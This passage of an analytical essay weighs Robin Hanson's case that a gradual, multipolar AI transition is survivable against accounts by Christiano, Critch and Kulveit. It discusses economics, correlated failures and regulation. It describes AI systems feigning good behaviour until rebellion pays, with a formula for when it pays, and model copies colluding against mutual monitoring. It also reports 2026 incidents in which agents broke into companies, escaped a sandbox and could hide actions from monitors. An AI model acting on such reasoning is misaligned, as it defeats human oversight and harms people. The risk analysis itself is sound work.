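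The leader would also have to forgo the income from its AI. The world's stock of AI computing power has been tripling every year. If that continued and the leader stopped buying chips, its share would fall from 30 to 10 per cent after one year and to about 3 per cent after two. At the present rate of investment, it would have to spend about $300 billion a year to keep its share, more than Amazon, the largest spender, plans for 2026. A very rich company might borrow enough to do this for about a year, and a government could pay for longer. The plan would make sense only if the leader expected its research to produce a decisive result before the money ran out.

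## Whether a shared transition could still be catastrophic

If no single project can outgrow the rest of the world, people can cross one route to disaster off the list. They still have to judge the other routes separately. Let L be the probability of a local takeoff, a the probability of catastrophe if one happens, and b the probability of catastrophe if many firms and countries share the transition. The overall probability of catastrophe is

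L·a + (1 − L)·b

Suppose Hanson persuades someone to lower their probability of a local takeoff from 50 to 5 per cent, and that they think a local takeoff would have a 60 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If they put the chance of catastrophe in a shared transition at 10 per cent, their overall probability of catastrophe falls from 35 to 12.5 per cent. If they put it at 50 per cent, their overall probability falls only from 55 to 50.5 per cent. Evidence about the size of innovations affects how likely a local takeoff is, but hardly at all how likely a shared transition is to be catastrophic.

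Paul Christiano, who expects progress to be continuous, still thinks the risk of catastrophe in a shared transition is large enough to worry about. His account of how that could happen is one of three that have shaped the debate.

### Systems that pursue measurable targets

Christiano (2019) tells two connected stories in *What failure looks like*. The first begins with the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try many messages to see which ones get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't find out this way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing crime. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through far more strategies for reaching a measurable goal.

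People therefore rely on stand-ins for what they care about, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police. At first they notice when a stand-in fails and correct it. Later the economy becomes too complicated for them to understand, so they use AI to make the corrections and judge the results by more measurements. In the end, police forces make people feel safe by hiding their own failures, and advisers manipulate investors into thinking their money has changed something. A country that slows down falls behind the others, and because people do get richer for a while, they never agree on when things went wrong.

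This story depends mainly on human judgement failing to keep up. One reader replied that people could also use AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman doubted that the halfway state could last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had already lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly everything else. If he is right, a decline lasting decades is less likely, but either of the two outcomes could still happen.

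Christiano's second story is about systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, since performing well would gain it more influence. He doesn't know how often training would produce one. Testers who reward good behaviour might also select for systems that are good at looking well behaved. These systems would stay useful until they could gain more from a breakdown than from cooperating. A war or a serious cyberattack might then start a chain of failures that people could not recover from.

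Suppose a system expects to gain F by continuing to cooperate, while rebelling would gain it K with probability q and nothing otherwise. Rebellion pays when

q × K > F

If K is 100 times F, the system cooperates until its chance of success passes 1 per cent. Years of good conduct may only mean that rebellion would have failed in those years. One rebellion can also raise every other system's chance of success, because people busy with one emergency are easier to defeat in the next. Many systems could therefore rebel together without having planned it.

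In a comment on Christiano's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose (a large F in the formula), so they would police each other. He noted that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but nobody expects that to happen. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that something similar happened in early twentieth-century China, where many army commanders became warlords without needing much coordination. Ngo's objection is strongest while order holds, because F shrinks for everyone once institutions start to collapse. Christiano thinks people will probably solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

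### Companies that escape their owners

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch blames competition itself. He imagines several software firms selling an AI assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Companies work faster when they let it make more decisions, and they overtake those that don't. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, power and robotics begin to trade mostly with each other, until this "production web" no longer needs anyone outside it.

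The web of companies sells people many goods at very low prices, so regulators who look for harm to consumers find none. Countries that regulate it strictly lose business to those that don't. By the time people agree that the companies are a threat, people depend on them for basic needs and could stop them only by fighting a civil war. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

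Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure drives it. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Fixing one AI system or shutting down one company might therefore change very little. In a faster version, the process takes about two years.

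Of the three accounts, this one challenges Hanson most directly, because he relies on competition to protect people. Christiano asked Critch why the shareholders lose out, since a company whose AI really served them would automate just as fully and produce just as much, but would give them the proceeds. If food or clean air became scarce, it would buy some for them.

Critch answered that company boards would tell their automated chief executives to consult them less and less, because consultation slows a company down. Each board would prefer that they all stop, but they would fail to agree. He also warned against treating nearly perfect control as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation applies only if errors build up and nobody corrects them. Christiano thought that an AI that kept its board happy while drifting from what the board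 wanted was simply a badly built AI.

They disagree about how much speed a company loses by staying under human control. If it loses very little, as Christiano believes, competition can't quickly push companies to give up that control. Shulman added that the United States, its main allies and China, which by his figures produce about two-fifths of world output, have regulated companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell these countries' leaders that they were going to die too. This is a strong reply, but it depends on the advisers being honest and the leaders acting before smaller countries or firms can match them.

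In that exchange, Critch personally estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of such a race causing human extinction this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single AI power.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control without any sudden advance and without any AI seeking power. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems can't run without people. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

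Both protections weaken as AI takes over work and decisions. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Rulers have always had to allow for the chance that soldiers and police officers will refuse orders, but an automated force might not refuse. Trouble in one area can also spread to the others, as when companies use their profits to influence laws.

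Attempts to fix the problem can make it worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people's living standards, but citizens then depend on the state for money while the state no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks prosperous. People could lose influence over culture in a similar way, as AI systems make most of what people read and watch and eventually produce much of culture for each other.

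The evidence from oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway has large oil revenues and a healthy democracy, probably in part because it was a democracy before it found oil. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a state stops depending on its citizens in one way. But Norway still needs its citizens' work, so it can't show what would happen if a state stopped needing that too.

This account assumes that competition will defeat anyone who keeps people in charge, and that people won't manage to act together to stop this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that its feedback loops run in only one direction. In the account, each change makes the next one worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He instead expects protest movements and countermovements to form, and countries to take different paths. Because people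 react to what they expect AI to do, the upheaval could begin before the technology arrives.

The criticism is fair, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and explain why they think it would fail. Opposition makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the outcome safer. Jedlička himself expects it could lead to major conflict, and in Christiano's second story a conflict between states is one possible trigger of a general failure.

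### Hanson's case for survival

Hanson thinks people already know a lot about this kind of problem. An owner (the principal) can't see everything a hired manager (the agent) does, so the manager can keep some of the gains, known as control rents, at the owner's expense. Competition keeps these rents tolerable because badly run organisations lose out to better-run ones.

In 2023 Hanson accepted that people might have more trouble controlling AI ventures than human ones, because people would be slower, less competent and culturally more distant from those in charge. He thought that even control rents two to four times as high would be tolerable and would leave people with "a rich and growing future". Occasional coups inside AI ventures did not worry him much either, as long as each venture was small.

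The conclusion depends on what share of output control rents take today, which he doesn't say. The last column of the table assumes that total output grows tenfold and that control rents' share of it quadruples.

| Control rents today | If they double | If they quadruple | Owners' income compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 20% | 8.4 times |
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 6.7 times |
| 20% | 40% | 80% | 2.5 times |
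| 25% | 50% | 100% | nothing |

Growth can thus make up for much bad management. In the third row, owners still gain even though managers take four-fifths of everything. But rents may compound when AI systems supervise other AI systems. If each of three layers takes 40 per cent of what reaches it, the owner keeps 22 per cent.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to Christiano, Hanson explains why he doesn't expect control rents to rise much further. He finds it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to activity, so an agent who does twice as much for you would also cause about twice the losses. In Christiano's story, losses grow so much faster than benefits that better agents leave people far worse off. Hanson knew of no support for this in the large academic literature on agents.

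Researchers have found that agents are harder to control when they can hide information and actions, are hard to replace, or can easily coordinate, and when results are noisy. Researchers haven't found that intelligence itself makes agents harder to control. Most economic models assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest control rents. Hanson suspects that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do better with more capable advisers, and he thinks anyone who claims that AI is radically different should have to show why.

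### What studies of human agents leave out

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, examined Hanson's argument and concluded that the findings of principal-agent research don't transfer easily to AI. Economists' models rarely include an agent who is more intelligent than the principal, and usually assume both are perfectly rational. Small changes in the assumptions can change the results a lot. We can also learn little from the models about agents who do something the principal had never thought of. Carlier and Davidson still considered them the best way to estimate how much wealth AI agents could accumulate.

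Another reason the standard models don't predict disasters is that the principal can always decline to hire anyone. She offers a contract only if she expects to gain from it, so the expected result can't be that she ends up much worse off than with no agent. This assumption is reasonable for a firm hiring a manager, but Christiano doubts that people will keep the option of refusing. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he said that once people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, they would have no alternative, and the workers could stop them from reversing the decision.

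Hanson's example of the child ruler is less comforting than he suggests. Edward V was twelve when he became king of England in 1483. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne within three months, and the boy disappeared. One case doesn't tell us how often this happened, and critics have pointed out that it would be more useful to compare child rulers with adult ones. They also noted that Hanson asks whether the average agent is dangerous, when a single powerful one might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

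Human agents also share a background with the people they work for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that contracts never cover every situation, and that culture and law fill the gaps. A courier told to deliver a parcel as fast as possible knows not to run anyone over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to find ways to build AI that fills such gaps as people do. Today's language models have learned many human norms from text, but a model can know a norm and still not follow it. Phelps and Ranson (2023) found that shopping assistants based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their users' goals in a simple task, though both models are now long out of date.

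Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more positive and sees the economics and law of agency as robust frameworks for handling many of the risks from AI agents. This is compatible with Carlier and Davidson's conclusion, because the law may cope well with an assistant that overspends its user's money but could do little about a system that no court can control.

AI does well on some items in Hanson's own list of what makes agents troublesome and badly on others. Owners can easily replace one copy of a model with another, which should lower control rents. They can also test it thousands of times in the same situation, which no employer can do with a manager. But AI systems may act too fast for people to follow, and large numbers of them can coordinate easily.

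### Wages and property after automation

Control rents concern what owners lose, but most people live mainly on wages. The average wage is labour's share of output times total output, divided by the number of workers. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share in the United States at around 60 per cent. The next table shows an imaginary economy where this share shrinks as AI takes over more tasks, while output grows and the number of workers stays the same.

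| Labour's share of output | Output compared with today | Average wage compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 1.7 times |
| 5% | 10 times | 0.8 times |
| 1% | 20 times | 0.3 times |

Wages rise at first and then collapse while a few tasks still need people, so rising wages early in the transition are little evidence that the gains will last. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found the same pattern in some of their 2024 simulations. In their model, wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for AI and investment keeps pace with automation, but they collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and AI reaches it.

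Once AI can do a whole job, the cost of using it limits the wage for that job. If an AI can do an hour of an accountant's work for $2, few clients will pay a person much more. The price of AI work might stay high for some time if computing power is scarce and has more valuable uses, but it should fall as companies add computing power.

People could then live on what they own. Hanson accepts that AIs might earn and save enough to control most capital eventually, but he regards this as a different worry from Christiano's. How fast it happens depends on how much each side saves. If everyone earns the same return, the average owner saves a fraction S of their income, and a person saves a fraction s, then by the time total wealth has grown by a factor of G, that person's share of it has changed by a factor of

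G^(s/S − 1)

For the table, we assume that total wealth grows 10,000-fold and the average owner saves 99 per cent.

| Fraction of income saved | Share of world wealth compared with the start | Wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.69 times | 6,900 times |
| 80% | 0.17 times | 1,700 times |
| 50% | 0.01 times | 105 times |
| 20% | 0.0006 times | 6 times |

Christiano used the case in the first row to argue that the share held by owners who spend money on human needs shrinks very slowly. He estimated that it would fall by about half, while the formula gives a little under a third. Either figure supports him against Critch, as long as these owners save nearly as much as everyone else. But most people save far less than 95 per cent of their income, and those with no property have nothing to save once their wages are gone.

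The last two columns roughly show how much of two kinds of goods people could afford. Factories can make more cars and computers, so someone whose wealth grows 105-fold can buy many more of them. Nobody can make much more land, and if its price rises in step with total wealth, the same person can afford a hundredth as much as before. Someone who already owned a house and a field would be much safer than someone who rented. Relative disempowerment could therefore become absolute if food, water or energy became scarce as land is. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz described a similar danger in 2018, in which AI systems multiply until people can't afford basic necessities.

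These figures depend on people earning the same returns as AI systems and on the law protecting what they own. People who own the most valuable assets at the start of a transition may not own the most valuable ones at the end. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who were much richer than entrepreneurs at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to them.

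History only partly supports Hanson's view that the property rights AIs uphold among themselves will protect people too. European settlers in North America enforced property law among themselves while taking land from its Indigenous inhabitants. Human property would be harder to single out if people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies, because taking it would threaten the AIs' own claims.

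### Copies of one model

Hanson's limit on the damage from AI coups depends on ventures failing separately. Suppose there are 1,000 equal ventures, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing control of its AI in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten ventures fail each year, and the chance that half of them fail in the same year is negligible. Now suppose they all use copies of one model, and a flaw in that model has a 1 per cent chance each year of making every copy rebel. The average is still ten failures a year, but in 99 years out of 100 no venture fails, and in the remaining year all 1,000 fail together. The chance of at least one such year in fifty is about 40 per cent.

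Average losses would be the same in both economies, but the second would have a perfect record until the day it failed. A handful of companies supply most of today's leading models, so thousands of firms may depend on very few separate systems.

Copies could also act together on purpose. A developer might run many copies of one model and rely on them to report each other's misconduct. If one copy decides a rule is worth breaking, the others are likely to decide the same, so they would make poor guards. The number of copies would greatly overstate the number of independent decisions. Copies with different tasks or information might still act differently.

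Ngo suggested that agents from competing developers would have more reason to expose each other. Researchers could test this by giving such agents a chance to gain from a joint attack in a simulation and counting how many report it. Rival systems might still share weaknesses, because developers train on much of the same text and sometimes on answers from each other's models.

Even a little overlap in the causes of failure would matter. Suppose five developers each supply a fifth of the economy, and each model has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in ten billion. If a tenth of each model's risk comes from a flaw common to all five, the chance rises to about one in a thousand.

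## What follows for acting now or waiting

Developers could look for shared flaws like these now, or wait until one causes trouble. Hanson would mostly wait, for economic reasons. He argues that if AI spreads through many firms over about a decade, problems will appear in working systems while each system is still a small part of the world. Ordinary testing will catch most of them, and people will fix them using knowledge that nobody has yet. He thinks rules written before then would do more harm than good.

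### Hanson's reasons for waiting

In his 2022 post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson imagines a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm and ignored its investors could do more damage, but Hanson thinks most of the loss would fall on those investors. Where bystanders might get hurt, he would require owners to carry liability insurance, as drivers do.

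He also thinks early work on control is poor value. He wrote on Overcoming Bias in 2023 that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons or organisations. Money saved now will also pay for more analysis later. At a return of 5 per cent a year, savings grow more than elevenfold in 50 years but only by 16 per cent in three. This is a good reason to wait if the transition to powerful AI is generations away, but a very weak one if it is close. Hanson's post placed the transition somewhere in "the next few centuries".

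Hanson accepts that some problems need early work, and that a local takeoff would be one of them. He is puzzled by experts who reject that scenario but still want to start early. One reason to do so is that laws, inspection methods and international agreements take years to develop, even if the technology arrives gradually.

Some people who expect dramatic change also favour waiting. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, told Wiblin that he puts the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent, but he would still let the problems take shape before regulating.

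### Economists on both sides

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a statement published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). It warns of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and far faster, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, told Lichtenberg (2026) that economists were "driving in the fog".

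John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. On the Cato Institute's podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, he said that if nobody knows what AI will do, nobody can steer it. He would deal with problems as they occur, the way people did with early aeroplanes. He wants anyone proposing a rule to first identify a market failure and show that the rule would fix it. Otherwise, he expects governments to protect whoever has political influence, including AI companies that have spent enormous sums and would like fewer competitors.

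The aviation comparison works because investigators are still alive after a crash to learn from it. Cochrane was also arguing mainly about jobs, where mistakes are easier to correct than a loss of control over AI.

Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, signed the statement. He had argued in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that people who feared AI were too willing to give the state more power. The statement calls for research and new institutions, not a halt, so his signature isn't necessarily a reversal.

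Acemoglu and Lensman give a more formal reason for caution in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society learns about a technology's risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical growth lowers the best rate of adoption. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

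Hanson would delay the rules until people know more, while Acemoglu and Lensman would delay some uses of AI for the same reason. The choice depends largely on whether a bad rule or a bad deployment is harder to undo.

### What nuclear power shows

Hanson thinks bad rules are very hard to undo. His main example is nuclear power, which he believes has fallen far short of its potential for seventy years because of regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes how American regulators kept tightening their requirements until new plants became uneconomical. The rules applied only in the United States but seem to have held back research everywhere, and countries building new plants still use designs from before 1970.

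Hanson extended the argument in his 2026 post *This Time Is Always Different*. People have often temporarily blocked big changes in some regions, and he thinks those regions usually suffered for it. He knows of no committee that had the power to hold back a change until it looked safe and then allowed it. He adds that a pause in AI would teach people little, because most of what they know about AI comes from using it.

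Fear did not stop nuclear power everywhere. France and South Korea get much of their electricity from reactors. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that a region that blocks a technology can look at its neighbours to see what it is missing, but a worldwide pause would leave nobody to compare with. The historical cases are therefore a poor guide to the losses from a global pause, which could be larger or smaller.

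The timing of the American nuclear rules also weakens Hanson's case for waiting. Regulators tightened them while dozens of reactors were running, and again after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They already had the practical experience he wants people to wait for, and by his account they still overreacted. If it takes a frightening accident to prompt legislation, waiting may produce harsher rules than preparing would.

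Genetic engineering is a counterexample to his claim about committees. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on safeguards. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them. But the biologists were a small community that depended heavily on public grants, and they gave up much less by waiting than an AI company would.

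### How much time a decade allows

Hanson expects the transition to last about a decade, which he thinks is plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. But if growth speeds up over the decade, most of the change comes near the end. The table assumes that the world economy's doubling time falls from 15 years to three months over the decade, and that the growth rate rises by the same percentage every year.

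| Years into the transition | Doubling time | Size of economy compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 years | 1 |
| 5 | 1.9 years | 2.1 times |
| 8 | 6.8 months | 18 times |
| 10 | 3 months | about 780 times |

Everyone would notice the economy doubling in the first five years, but acting on it would be difficult. If legislators proposed a law in the fifth year and passed it in the eighth, the economy would have grown more than eightfold in those three years. The European Union's AI Act took a little over three years, from April 2021 to August 2024, and ChatGPT appeared about halfway through.

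Institutions can also misread a trend for years. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that the International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that growth in solar power would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year.

Companies can react faster than legislatures, and Hanson relies on them to do most of the testing. But they bear only part of the harm from a failure. For example, most of the AI agents that broke into companies in 2026 did not belong to the companies they broke into.

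### Coordination among many developers

Hanson himself says that a distributed transition makes some problems harder to prevent. In 2018 he wrote that if one system dominated the world, designing it so that its values won't drift might be enough. With many systems of similar ability, stopping a general drift would need strong global governance, which he called "a tall order anytime soon". According to *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he thinks preventing broad social change over centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a few local disasters such as nuclear war.

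Hanson sees this as a reason not to try, but someone who fears the drift could equally take it as a reason to start early. If each developer has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep to it is 59 per cent with five developers and 12 per cent with twenty. A local takeoff needs less coordination once a winner emerges, but before then people would have to watch every project that might win.

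Whether firms stop racing also depends on trust. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) summarises a model of firms racing towards a disaster. With low trust, they always race to ruin. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to ruin, and with high trust an endless race becomes very unlikely. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that companies need ways to verify each other's claims about slowing down.

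Rules could reduce the number of developers, which would make agreement easier but weaken the competition Hanson's argument relies on. From the New World's *AI 2027* cites an estimate that a single American reporting rule may take a business up to 1,140 hours. At $150 an hour, that costs $171,000, or about 9 per cent of a $2 million budget. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in little more than a minute. A few companies already control most of the computing power, so a rule with a high fixed cost could leave them with even fewer challengers.

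### What the pauses of 2026 tell us

Hanson predicted in 2019 that people would see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, according to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*. People did see signs in 2026. Nine days after OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 test runs had shown Claude breaking into three organisations. On 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these and several other cases. The public learned of Google's intrusions about four months after they happened, and some of the harm came from testing that was meant to prevent it.

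OpenAI's response to a security failure is an example of how companies learn. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

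Hanson could fairly call this learning from experience. The failure was visible, and OpenAI stopped and repaired faults that nobody could have listed in 2008. OpenAI also learned something during the pause, which counts against his claim that people learn little during one. But it did so by continuing to run its agents.

A critic would point out that this failure came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Visible incidents are reassuring only if serious ones are no easier to hide, and outside evaluators found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

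On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused general release of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to research its successors.

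Supporters of waiting can point out that a company slowed down without a law requiring it, and that its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Supporters of early rules can reply that the pause was shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommends. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. In an industry growing tenfold a year, rivals would gain about 9 per cent on a company that stood still for 14 days, but about 76 per cent on one that stood still for 90. A company that only keeps its newest model out of research would lose less, but it would have the same incentive to keep the pause short. Amodei also asked for legislation, including mandatory testing.

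These events are modest evidence for Hanson's prediction that problems will become visible, and weak evidence that people will always have time to fix them. In 2023 he wanted to work harder on controls "when we better see concrete serious control problems". AI agents breaking into other companies seem to meet that condition, so his own case for postponing work on control largely no longer applies. His separate case against a general pause still stands.

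### Policies for different scenarios

Hanson has proposed one policy for people who disagree about the risk. In *Foom Liability* (2023), he looks for rules that would bring large benefits if a local takeoff is likely and cost little if it isn't. He expects many near misses for every catastrophe, so he would make developers pay heavily for those, whether or not they had been careful. The damages would be

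D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. Legislators would set M above zero and F above 1. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm: self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide scope of tasks, deliberate deception, negligent monitoring, greatly changed values, fighting the owners for control, and stealing other people's property. If M and H are each $1 million and F is 3, a harm with no warning signs costs $2 million, one with four costs $162 million, and one with all eight costs about $13 billion. Developers would have to carry insurance for such sums.

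Yudkowsky said he could see this helping if countries enforced it worldwide. A LessWrong post also called *Foom Liability* describes first reading the idea as a near-total ban on advanced AI, but concludes that it would be a modest improvement. The fear of a ban has some basis. Gans (2024) cites research finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Heavy damages also give developers a reason to hide near misses, so the scheme needs inspectors or protected whistleblowers to work.

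| Policy | One runaway project | A few dominant companies | Many competing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix problems as they appear | Fails if the first serious problem is fatal | Risky, because dominance is hard to reverse | Suits separate, repairable failures |
| Liability for near misses | Helps if near misses come first | Helps, though giants can absorb more | Helps with accidents but not slow loss of influence |
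| Outside evaluators with access to internal models | Helps most | Helps, with few companies to watch | Costly to extend to everyone |
| Waiting period before AI does research | Slows the feedback | Slows the leader | Needs nearly everyone to comply |
| Approval before public release | Misses models kept inside | May protect the leaders | Catches faults in single products |
| Wider access to computing power | Lets more projects try | Helps most | Makes agreement harder |

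Some of these policies work against each other. Spreading computing power limits the largest companies but also increases the number of developers that a waiting period must cover. A pause that covered only public releases could even help a leading developer that kept using its best model for research.

Evaluators with access to internal models are useful in all three scenarios and cost relatively little if Hanson is right, but their findings matter only if somebody has to act on them. Amodei proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Legislators could pass such a rule now and leave most developers alone until a model reached a threshold. That would answer part of Hanson's objection to early restrictions, but legislators would still have to choose the thresholds before gaining the experience he wants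 them to wait for.
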